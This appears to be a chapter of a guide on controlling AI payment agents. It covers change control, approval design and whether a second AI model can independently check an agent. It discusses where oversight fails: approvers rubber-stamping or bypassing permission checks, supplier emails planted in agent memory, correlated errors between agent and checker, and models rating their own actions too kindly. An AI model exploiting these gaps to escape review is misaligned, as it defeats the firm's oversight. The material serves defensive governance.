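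Starting July 27, Knight copied the new code to its eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure that required a second technician to review the work, and none did. On August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg, which could no longer detect when to stop. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, leaving Knight with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and $3.15 billion of short positions (sales of shares it did not own).

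The SEC concluded that a written procedure for a "simple double-check" could have caught the server that lacked the new code and prevented the events. That seems right, provided the second technician made the right check. If she had tested the new code on any of the seven good servers, she would have seen it work. To find the problem, she would have needed a list of all eight servers and a comparison of what was installed on each.

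The firm should give each approved combination of an agent's instructions, tools, documents and model a release number. After a change, someone other than the person who installed it should confirm that every running copy has the new number. The installer should also remove old instructions and unused tools, because a later change could reactivate them, as happened with Power Peg.

Releasing a change gradually is good practice, but it did not prevent Knight's failure, even though Knight spread its release over several days. The trading program that used the flag did not open until August 1, so the fault presumably could not appear before then. Likewise, a firm that changes how its agent handles invoices in euros learns nothing about that change from a week without errors if every invoice that week is in dollars.

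Knight also had a $2 million position limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up. That limit might have contained the loss if it had been connected to the router. Senior staff saw the positions growing, but the screen they were using did not display the limits and could not stop orders. The $400,000 limit in the invoice agent's mandate would be just as ineffective if it existed only in the document.

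Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule governing brokers' access to markets.

### What can change an agent, and who decides

Knight's technicians knew they were releasing a change, but an agent's behavior can also change through events that nobody at the firm considers a release. The table lists the main ways an agent's behavior can change and divides responsibility for each among a proposer, a tester and an approver. In every row, the tester is someone who did not make the change.

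| What changes | Who may propose it | How the tester checks it | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The owner or the builder | Runs the old and new versions on the full test set | The approver of the deployment |
| Tools | The builder, with the owner if the tool allows a new kind of action | Runs the test set and attempts each forbidden action | The approver of the deployment, before the administrator grants access |
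| Reference documents | The department that keeps the document | Reruns the invoices that the document affects | A reviewer in that department who did not edit it |
| Memory | The agent, or an employee who corrects it | Runs the test set with the new notes loaded | The approver of the deployment, in batches |
| The vendor's model version | The vendor or the builder | Runs the full test set, including every made-up case | The approver of the deployment |

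If any of these changes would take the agent outside its mandate, the owner must first amend the mandate and get the amendment approved. Otherwise, a builder could gradually widen the agent's job by adding tools.

The model chooses among tools partly based on their descriptions, so a new description can change what the agent does even if the tool's code stays the same. This kind of change is easy to miss. If an outside company supplies the tool, that company may rewrite the description.

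Reference documents are the policies, price lists and supplier records that an agent looks up. The people who edit them usually don't know that they are changing how the agent behaves. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that approves a vendor under a risk threshold. Six months later, an auditor finds that the company had revised the threshold a year before the approval. The old policy was still stored beside the new one, the search software returned the old one because its text was relevant, and no record showed which version the agent had read.

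ContextNest is a set of rules and software for preventing this. It assigns people to documents as viewers, editors or reviewers, and applies a separation-of-duties rule to approvals. Agents can read only approved and published versions, and the software logs which version an agent used.

The case for ContextNest rests more on the reasoning behind it than on the first results. In a test that its developers designed around outdated documents, answers to 30 questions passed 97% of the time with ContextNest and 90% to 93% with ordinary keyword search, a difference of one or two answers. A second experiment is more relevant to change control. Sulpovar and colleagues repeated identical queries on a collection of 1,060 documents. A common type of search, which uses an approximate method to find text with similar meaning, returned different sets of documents on 80% of the queries. An agent that uses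 such a search may pass its test with one set of documents and work from another the next day, even though nobody has changed anything. Keyword search returned the same documents every time, as ContextNest did, so a firm can get that stability without new software.

Memory is the hardest of the five to control, because the agent writes it while working. Suppose a supplier's email says that its invoices never need a purchase order, and the agent saves this as a note. The supplier has then changed how the agent handles all its later invoices, much as if it had edited the agent's instructions. A cautious firm would delete the agent's notes at the end of each day, except those a person has approved. The agent may then have to relearn the layout of an unusual invoice, but for an agent that makes payments, the added safety probably justifies the inconvenience.

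The firm doesn't control when the model version changes. Many vendors let customers stay on a fixed version for a while and then withdraw it. The approver can refuse the new version until then, but afterwards has to accept it, find another model or switch the agent off, so it helps to test a new version as soon as it comes out. If a vendor may update a model without changing its name, the firm can run the same set of invoices every morning and compare the results. By the arithmetic above, a set of 100 invoices will reveal a collapse in accuracy but usually not a doubling of a 1% error rate.

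People are most likely to resist this arrangement when a change is small, such as when they have to run 1,000 invoices because an engineer has corrected a spelling mistake in the instructions. The firm can allow a shorter test for changes that look trivial, but the tester should decide which ones qualify, because a harmful change can look trivial, as Knight's decision to move a counting function in 2005 probably did.

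### Emergency changes

Sometimes a fault is costing money and the firm can't wait for a full test. Knight's staff faced this on August 1, and they looked for the fault while the router was still sending orders to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had Power Peg on them, so they began to malfunction like the eighth. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide its staff in such an incident, and that they had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

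An emergency procedure for an agent should begin with stopping it, which anyone may do. Diagnosis can wait until payments have stopped. If stopping the agent would itself cause harm, as with one that orders medicines for a hospital, the mandate should specify who takes over the work and how.

One person can also be allowed to restrict the agent by lowering a limit or withdrawing a tool. Any change that lets it do more, even for an hour, should need two people, normally the builder and the approver of the deployment or a deputy. Going back to an earlier version needs two people as well, because that version may never have run with today's tools and documents. This risk is easy to miss because going back seems safe, as it presumably did to Knight's staff. The firm can go back with more confidence if it keeps its last approved release and everything that release depended on.

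An emergency change should expire automatically, for example after 24 hours, unless it has passed the ordinary test and approval by then. Without an expiry, a temporary fix tends to become permanent because everyone is busy and it seems to work. On the next working day, the monitor reviews the payments that the agent made under the change, and the tester runs the usual test cases.

The later review should also cover where else the same fault could occur. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million when the market opened. Knight changed that one system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. Ten months later, mistaken orders went out from another of its systems.

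### Independent validation and the US bank guidance

Banks have long had one group build a model and another look for faults in it, a practice they call model validation. In the United States, the main text on it for 15 years was guidance known as SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, issued in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017.

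The central idea of SR 11-7 was "effective challenge", in which people who understand a model and have no stake in its approval look for its weaknesses and have enough standing in the bank to get them fixed. They examine whether the model's design makes sense, whether it keeps working as conditions change, and how its estimates compare with actual outcomes. In general, they should be neither the model's developers nor its users. Developers could do some of the testing, as long as someone independent reviewed that work critically.

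JPMorgan's reviewers approved the Chief Investment Office's new VaR model based on the office's own tests, even though SR 11-7 was already in force. The reviewers were independent of the desk, as the guidance intended, but they did not challenge it.

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) also supersedes a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists two more withdrawn documents, the OCC's 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and its examiners' handbook on model risk. A vendor or consultant who offers to make an agent "SR 11-7 compliant" is therefore citing withdrawn guidance.

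The OCC's new guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative and agentic AI from its scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Even without that exclusion, the invoice agent might not have counted as a model. The guidance defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates, and the agent produces payments. The guidance still covers AI that is neither generative nor agentic, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes. If a bank's agent uses a conventional credit-scoring model before it offers a loan, the guidance applies to the scoring model but not to the agent.

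The new text is also less strict about the models it does cover. The OCC expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and says that it sets no enforceable standards and that banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. Independent challenge remains part of the framework, according to the FDIC's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies said in April that they planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents. Meanwhile, bankers have to work out many of the questions about agents on their own, according to American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

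The exclusion doesn't permit a bank to let one engineer build, test and approve an agent. The Basel Committee's principle on segregating duties applies to all of a bank's activities, whatever software carries them out. A bank can also use the methods of validation voluntarily. Its validators can't say much about the design of a vendor's language model that they can't inspect, but they can check the agent's payments against the correct ones, using invoices the builder has never seen, and withhold approval until the builder fixes the problems they find.

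## Approving actions and what a second signature achieves

The invoice agent's mandate lets it pay up to $5,000 without asking anyone. Whoever set that limit also decided how many payments a human reviewer reads each day and how long she has for each. If the limit is too low, she will sign for payments she has hardly looked at, and if it is too high, most of the agent's mistakes will never reach her.

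### Four ways to approve

A firm can have a person approve every action, only actions above a threshold, a whole batch at once, or a fixed procedure that the agent then repeats.

Requiring approval for every action works well when the actions are rare and hard to reverse, such as adding a supplier or changing bank details. The approver sees every request, including those that look small. The same rule is much harder to apply to 400 payments a day.

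A threshold lets the approver concentrate on the payments where a mistake would cost the most. But payments below the threshold go out without the approver reading them, and anyone who knows the figure can stay under it by splitting a large payment. Even with the mandate's daily limit per supplier, the agent could pay the $40,000 steel invoice in small parts over four days. To prevent that, the payment system should add up all payments against an invoice, over any length of time, and require approval once the total passes $5,000.

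People also split transactions for innocent reasons. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) on Citigroup's London trading company describes a case from May 2018. A client wanted the firm to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move its holding from another bank. The exchange rejected the purchase because it exceeded a €20 million cap on order size, so staff split it in two. Only the first part, for 2 million shares, went through before the market closed, and staff had not yet noticed that the exchange had rejected the matching sale too. The lone purchase pushed up the price, and the firm lost $2.7 million. The cap was not an approval threshold, but an agent with an invoice to pay by Friday might well split the payment to get under one, so a split payment needs investigating but is not in itself evidence of fraud.

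Thresholds also need protection from changes by the people they restrict. At the same firm, traders changed the maximum size in a price-quoting system about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval the firm's rules required. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that 31 of these changes raised the limit, and that the traders hadn't known they needed approval.

Instead of splitting a payment, a fraudster who knows the threshold may be able to send a separate false invoice for $4,900 every week. As a defense, the approver can read a few randomly chosen small payments before they go out. Suppose 360 of the 400 daily payments are below the threshold and she reads 20 of them. Each false invoice then has a 1 in 18 chance of reaching her. If she recognizes half of the false invoices she reads, the chance that she catches at least one in 50 weeks is about 76%. On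 average, though, she would take 36 weeks to catch one, and the firm would have lost about $170,000 by then.

When payments are approved in a batch, the approver sees the day's payments as one list. Errors such as two equal payments to the same supplier or a total twice the usual size are easier to find this way than when reviewing payments one at a time. A wrong account number is harder to find because it looks much like the others. The approver also needs a way to remove one payment and release the rest. If she can only approve or delay a batch of 400 payments as a whole, she will be under pressure to approve it.

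The firm can also approve a procedure once, so that the approver does one careful review instead of signing for the same payment every month. A monthly rent of $12,000 suits this because the approval can fix the landlord's account, the amount and the date, and the payment system can refuse anything that differs. The risk is that an approval covers more than anyone intended. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, lets users write standing approvals for the commands it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written at least one by June 2026, and that many of these rules allowed practically any command.

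### One approver and 400 payments

An approver who reads all 400 payments in an eight-hour day without a break has 72 seconds for each. In that time she has to open and compare the invoice, the purchase order and the delivery record. If she reads only the 40 payments above $5,000, she has 12 minutes for each. The firm would need ten approvers to give all 400 payments 12 minutes each.

Suppose she catches 30% of wrong payments when she has 72 seconds for each and 90% when she has 12 minutes. Four payments a day are wrong, and if errors are equally common among large and small payments, 3.6 of those are below the threshold. When she reads everything, she misses 2.8 wrong payments a day. The threshold lets more errors through, because she misses only 0.04 of the large ones but never sees the 3.6 small ones, for a total of 3.64 a day.

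It also saves more money. Suppose small payments average $700 and large ones $20,000, and the full amount of each wrong payment is at risk. Over 250 working days, the agent makes 1,000 wrong payments worth $2.63 million. The table shows how much of that gets past the approver.

| How the approver spends her eight hours | Wrong payments missed in a year | Value of the missed payments |
|---|---|---|
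| All 400 payments, 72 seconds each | 700 | $1.84 million |
| The 40 payments above $5,000, 12 minutes each | 910 | $830,000 |
| The 40 payments above $5,000, 10 minutes each, and 40 suspicious small ones, 2 minutes each | 685 | $670,000 |

For the last row, the payment system picks out 40 small payments that look odd, such as those that resemble an earlier payment or go to an account that changed recently. The figures assume that these 40 include half of the small errors, that she catches half of those, and that she still catches 90% of the large errors in 10 minutes. This arrangement does best on both counts, but only if the payment system is reasonably good at spotting odd payments. The agent should not choose the 40, because it would be unlikely to pick invoices it had misread without noticing.

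The catch rates are invented, so the comparison should be checked at other rates. An approver who spends 72 seconds reading each payment would have to catch more than 68% of the wrong ones to save more money than the simple threshold, but only 9% to stop more errors. A firm whose small errors are harmless should therefore prefer the threshold. A clinic that uses an agent to order medicines might not, since an inexpensive order can hurt a patient as badly as an expensive one.

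### Three approvals for the Revlon payment

Adding another approver can still miss an error. In August 2020, three people at Citibank approved a payment, and the bank still sent out nearly $900 million by mistake.

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On August 11 it intended to pay them about $7.8 million in interest. One employee of a contractor entered the transaction, a second checked it, and a senior manager at Citibank gave the final approval. They processed it in the bank's software as a repayment of the whole loan, and meant to divert the principal to an internal account so that only the interest would leave the bank. According to the trial judge, Jesse Furman, this required setting three fields, but the staff set only one. All three people believed that one was enough. The software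 warned that money would leave the bank but did not show the amount.

If three people each miss 5% of errors independently, only one error in 8,000 gets past all of them. The Revlon error got past three people because they shared the same false belief about the software, and a fourth person with the same training would probably have approved it too. A different kind of check would have been much more likely to catch the error. Someone who knew nothing about the software's fields but compared the sum about to leave the bank with the interest due would have seen that it was more than 100 times too large.

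Getting the money back was slow, even though it had gone to genuine lenders. Choate (2022), a law firm, reports that lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, while a group of fund managers refused to return more than $500 million. The managers had some reason to refuse, since the borrower owed the money. *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), the appeal court's opinion, puts the outstanding debt on their loans at $559 million. The trial judge ruled in February 2021 that they could keep the payments, but the appeal court overturned his judgment in September 2022. Citibank settled with the last ten lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*. A firm that grades its agent's payments by how easily it could undo them should consider that a creditor may be less willing to return an early repayment than a supplier is to return a duplicate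 payment.

### What studies of second checks have found

Banks rarely publish how many errors their second signatures catch. Hospitals have better data, because many require two nurses to check certain medicines and researchers can observe the checks.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to say that double-checking reduces errors. It rated three of the studies as good. One of these linked double-checking with fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 looked at harm to patients. The most encouraging result came from a trial with a simulated patient, in which researchers planted errors and assigned nurses to check alone or in pairs. Among pairs, 33% noticed a wrong dose, compared with 9% of nurses who checked alone,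 and 100% noticed a wrong drug, compared with 54%. But the pairs were giving insulin and the single nurses a different drug, and people may take more care with insulin anyway.

A larger study, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook and colleagues, 2021), suggests a reason. Observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of these, and the nurses nearly always did one. But only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by stating the expected dose. The researchers call this a primed check.

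Where the hospital required double-checks, the odds of an error were 11% lower for doses that got one than for doses that didn't. The uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the difference could easily be chance. Only 231 of these doses had an incomplete check or none, so the comparison group was small. The study therefore can't rule out a useful benefit from primed checks, and its 36 cases of independent checks are too few to conclude much about them.

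Nurses also chose to double-check 416 doses that didn't require it, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for these. Perhaps nurses ask for help when they have a doubt, and the second nurse then checks carefully. Or perhaps careful nurses both ask for more checks and make fewer errors. If the first explanation is right, an agent that passes on a few doubtful invoices and explains the doubt will get a more careful review from an approver than one that passes on every invoice.

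Other studies help explain how a second check can miss an error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have stopped when they double-checked, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had discussed the step that was wrong without noticing the error. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation, participants typically carried out one of the seven parts of a double-check. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the research, points out that a record of a check doesn't show whether it was done well. Similarly, a payment system's log records that a second person logged in and clicked, but not whether she opened the invoice.

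Double-checks in the children's hospital took 6.4 minutes on average. At that rate, checking 400 payments a day would require almost 43 hours of work daily, or more than five full-time employees.

A second signature is also supposed to deter dishonesty, and economists have tested this with bribery games. One player can pay another for a favor that harms outsiders, and both face a small risk of being caught and heavily penalized. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, found that introducing the four-eyes principle into a standard game of this kind made players more corrupt. Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, found in a related experiment in China and Germany that groups behaved more corruptly than individuals, both in offering bribes and in taking them. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less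 than one?*, added a second person on the briber's side. This made no difference when people played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

These results are less damaging to segregation of duties than they look. Partners in such a game tend to gain from the same bribe and can talk each other into it, while an approver normally gains nothing from a false invoice unless somebody pays her. The experiments are more worrying for a firm that gives both parties the same incentive. When an agent prepares the payments, those parties are the engineer who wrote its instructions and the approver. If both earn a bonus for paying invoices on time, they both have a reason to let doubtful ones through.

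### 711 warnings in one box

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading company wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for share index units instead of the field for the dollar value. A unit cost about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks. The trader then checked a field that normally displayed the order's value. It had no price that morning, so it used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. The trader was expecting to see 58 million and carried on.

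The software next opened a box containing 711 warnings, with the first 18 visible. The Prudential Regulation Authority counted 65 hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and the rest were soft warnings. The soft warning about the order's total value was at the bottom of the list, and stated only that the total was unavailable because of missing market data. The trader could cancel the whole order or override all the soft warnings with one click, and chose to override them without scrolling down.

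The hard blocks removed $248 billion of the order. A final box showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The firm sold $1.4 billion of shares in the 14 minutes before the trader noticed and canceled the order. It lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

The trader was confirming their own work, so the case doesn't test a second signature. It does show how little people read warnings that arrive often and in bulk. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader had explained that the box often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits. Three months before that, the firm's internal auditors had reported that nobody was monitoring whether such overrides were appropriate.

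Both regulators stressed that the London desk had no hard limit on an order's total value. The firm's New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error. The Financial Conduct Authority concluded that a similar limit in London would have canceled the entire order. London did have a hard limit of $2 billion per stock, but it was too high to be much use, and the firm cut it to $250 million three days after the error.

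If the manufacturer has never had a genuine invoice above $500,000, its payment system should reject one for $5 million instead of sending it to the approver. She should get only requests that she might reasonably approve or reject. If a payment triggers several warnings, the system should show the most serious one first and require her to answer it separately. If the system can't calculate a total needed for a warning, it should stop the payment, because the decision may depend on that total.

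### How often people say yes

People asked to approve an agent's actions approve nearly all of them. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission to do something, such as run a command, but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

The 97% approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because the rate alone can't distinguish a good approver from a useless one. Four of the invoice agent's 400 daily payments are wrong, so an approver who read them all and made no mistakes would approve 396, or 99%. One who clicked without looking would approve 100%. One who approved 97% would reject 12 payments a day, but could still let all four wrong ones through. The contrast with plans is suggestive, but a user may reject a safe plan because she wants the program built another way.

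Testing whether approvers are paying attention requires knowing which requests they should reject. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

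Anthropic used these results to argue for its own product, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were working in a practice environment, and might have looked harder if their own files had been at risk. These caveats don't easily explain the decline over a session, which is a reason against asking one person to approve 400 payments a day. The 30% catch rate assumed above for quick reviews may be too high. At a catch rate of 13.6%, an approver who reviewed every payment would miss 864 of the 1,000 wrong payments in a year.

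Frequent approval requests also lead people to avoid them. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about a kind of command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off. Human approval is still useful for the actions that matter most. Anthropic says in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that its automated check should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

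A firm can measure its own approvers in a similar way, by adding a few false invoices to the queue each month. The payment system must refuse these invoices even if someone approves them. A handful of tests won't give a precise catch rate, but if an approver accepts nine false invoices out of ten, the firm has learned enough to change her workload.

### What the approver sees and what the approval covers

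For each large payment, the approver needs the supplier's name and account number, the date the account number last changed, the amount, the purchase order, the delivery record, and any amount already paid against that order. She also needs to know why the payment came to her. The payment system should collect all this from the firm's own records, because if the agent misread a figure, its summary would repeat the error.

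The hospital studies suggest that a screen showing the agent's amount with a green tick beside it primes the approver, much as the first nurse primes the second. For the largest payments, the software could go further by hiding the agent's figure, asking the approver to enter the amount she gets from the invoice and purchase order, and then comparing the two. This takes longer, but an approver with 10 or 12 minutes can manage it. She should also form her own view before reading the agent's explanation, because agents write persuasively even when they are wrong. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its automated check for much the same reason.

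The approver should approve the effect of an action, not the settings meant to produce it. The three people who approved the Revlon payment looked at fields in a form. They would have had a much better chance of stopping it if the screen had shown that $900 million was about to leave the bank and who would receive it.

Approval has to be enforced outside the model. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, found that instructions to a model were a poor substitute for an external approval gate, although the gate also blocked about one in nine legitimate tasks.

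An approval must apply only to what the approver saw. Suppose she approves a $40,000 payment to a steel supplier at 10 a.m. and the payment goes out at 4 p.m. If someone changes the supplier's bank details at noon, and the system has recorded only that she approved invoice 1187, the money will go to the new account under her approval.

European Union rules deal with this problem for online payments. Under standards that took effect in 2019, a customer's bank generally has to show her the amount and the payee, and tie the payment's authentication code to both. Changing either invalidates the code, and the bank may accept each code only once. For a batch, the code covers the total and the list of payees, which leaves a small gap because someone could move $10,000 from one listed payee to another without changing either.

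A firm can ensure that its agent's payments match what was approved by having the payment system store a copy of every line the approver saw, including account numbers. Just before paying, the system compares the copy with the payment. If they differ, the approval is void and the payment goes back to the approver.

Single-use approvals prevent accidental duplicate payments as well as fraud. Suppose the agent sends the $40,000 payment, the connection fails before the bank's confirmation arrives, and the agent tries again. If the approval still works, the supplier gets $80,000. With a single-use approval, the system refuses the second attempt, and someone can check with the bank whether the first payment went through.

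With strict binding, the approver will sometimes have to approve a payment again after a trivial correction. The firm can reduce this nuisance by excluding harmless fields, such as an internal note, from the comparison. The account number, amount, currency and invoice number should always be included.

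## Whether a second AI can be the checker

A human approver can't carefully read all 400 of the invoice agent's daily payments, but a second AI model could read every one before it goes out. If the firm lets that model stop the agent's payments, it has an AI checker. Whether the model's review counts as an independent check depends mainly on how often it makes the same mistakes as the agent.

### What an AI checker does well

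The strongest evidence for AI checkers comes from Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, in which its automated check did far better than human testers. The check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that the check had allowed. Anthropic also reports that the check's block rate stayed the same however long a session lasted. The check is cheap enough that Anthropic no longer charges subscribers on most plans for it.

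Results from real use also favor the automated check but are less reliable. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with human approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. People who turn the check on may do different work from those who don't, and a model graded the harm.

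However, the commands in the experiment were clearly dangerous, whereas a wrong payment usually looks ordinary. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test on 128 ambiguous requests in which an earlier version of the check missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. If an agent misreads a $1,900 invoice as $9,100, the resulting payment is probably more like those requests than like a command to delete a database.

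### Why two agents can be weaker than two people

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that having one agent act and another review the action is less secure than dividing those tasks between two people. A second person is useful because she knows different things and her errors are fairly uncorrelated with the first person's. Agents that learned from similar data are likely to share blind spots, and the same misleading input may fool both. The paper therefore advises against relying on agents to review each other as the main safeguard. It considers human review, limits enforced by hardware, and formal verification (mathematical proof that software behaves as specified) more independent, but warns that tired human reviewers will approve requests without checking them.

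This is expert opinion, and some of the experts work for companies that sell AI security services. But other researchers have tested parts of the argument, including the part about misleading inputs. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that 13 models ranked sources in much the same order when the sources disagreed, with an agreement of 0.83 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Eleven of the 13 ranked institutions above private individuals. A forged letter that appears to come from a bank might therefore deceive both the agent and its checker. Clerks trust letterheads too, but one who has dealt with the supplier for years may notice that the letter sounds wrong.

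### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

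These figures describe what happens when both models are wrong. A firm with an AI checker also needs to know how often the second model is wrong when the first is. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for three more recent models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model picked the better of two answers in 400 test pairs and was right 91% to 93% of the time. When one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. The researchers estimate that the three models together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

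Some of this overlap may come from the test itself. If the answer key is wrong for a pair, three good judges will all appear to err on it. Some pairs are also harder than others. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard other leading models found each pair, the average correlation between the errors of six such models fell from 0.47 to 0.28. Their errors were still far from independent.

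Adding more models helps less than the correlations between pairs of models suggest. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, while the pairwise correlations had implied a shared failure rate of about 2%.

People's errors overlap too, though apparently less. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a forecasting study, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models from different companies, while the typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. But forecasting is very different from checking invoices, and two clerks with the same training may share more errors than forecasters who don't know each other.

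### What shared mistakes cost

Suppose the firm puts two AI checkers between the invoice agent and the bank, and each misses 10% of wrong payments. The agent makes 4 wrong payments a day, so on average one gets past the first checker every two and a half days. How many of those also get past the second depends on how often both checkers miss the same payment.

| Share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses | One wrong payment gets through about every | Wrong payments in 250 working days |
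|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 25 days | 10 |
| 30% | 8 days | 30 |
| 60% | 4 days | 60 |
| 100% | 2.5 days | 100 |

The 60% row corresponds to a correlation of 0.56, the average that Hossain and colleagues found for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. If the missed payments are of average size, the difference between missing 10 and missing 60 is about $130,000 a year. Testing each checker separately won't reveal this difference, because each one catches 90% of wrong payments in every row.

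To find out which row it is in, the firm can run both checkers on 100 payments it knows were wrong. The first should miss about 10. If the second misses one or two of those 10, the checkers are close to independent, and if it misses six, they are not. The firm should add some invented errors, because its list leaves out wrong payments that nobody noticed.

A single checker can also make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose the checker, like the agent, misreads one invoice in 100. If their errors were independent, the checker would let through one of the agent's errors every 25 days. If it misreads 64% of the invoices that the agent misreads, it could let through two or three a day. That estimate is pessimistic, because a question with two possible answers has only one wrong answer, while an invoice can be misread in many ways. If both misread an invoice, but the agent reads $9,100 and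 the checker reads $7,900, the disagreement exposes the error. Still, the firm should test the checker on the agent's mistakes.

Additional checkers also raise false alarms, which matter more when errors are rare. *The More the Better?* (2026) compared a single agent with a divided review on a financial task. For one model, its figures imply about 22 additional false alarms (with an uncertainty range of about 1 to 64) for each additional error caught when 1% of cases are wrong, as with the invoice agent. The study recommends comparing a divided review with a single agent that gets the same number of attempts, since some of the benefit may come from checking each case more than once.

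### When a model checks its own work

The cheapest arrangement is to ask the agent's own model whether each payment looks right. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by having them rate an action either in the conversation where they had just taken it or in a fresh one. Models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct in the original conversation. In a coding test, models rated a working fix above a failing one 99% of the time in a fresh conversation, but 89% of the time when they rated a fix in the same response that produced it.

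Telling a model that it had written the work did not by itself produce the bias, so the firm can avoid most of it by starting a new conversation for every check. The bias was also much weaker when models rated someone else's work, so a firm that tests its checker on a fixed set of examples may overestimate how well the checker judges its own payments.

A fresh conversation does not remove every form of favoritism. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every model ranked its own answers higher than outside judges ranked them. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%, so hiding the names is not much of a safeguard. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that some apparent favoritism is just poor judgment on hard questions. To tell the two apart, it proposes comparing how often a model prefers its own wrong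 answer with how often it prefers an equally wrong answer from a similar model. The distinction matters for understanding models but less for the firm, because either way the checker approves mistakes it would have made itself.

### Ways to make the checker more independent

Evidence is mixed on whether choosing a checker from a different provider reduces shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between models from the same provider. Chen found that changing provider helped slightly, with correlations of 0.46 across providers and 0.53 within one.

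Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had models review 30 programs and documents that contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from using a different model. A lightweight model from another vendor did no better than the original model.

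Weak models make different mistakes from strong ones. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time on a task where guessing gives half. By the formula for correlated misses, such a model would err on a little under half of the cases a strong model got wrong and about a third of those it got right. An invoice checker this inaccurate would raise well over a hundred false alarms a day.

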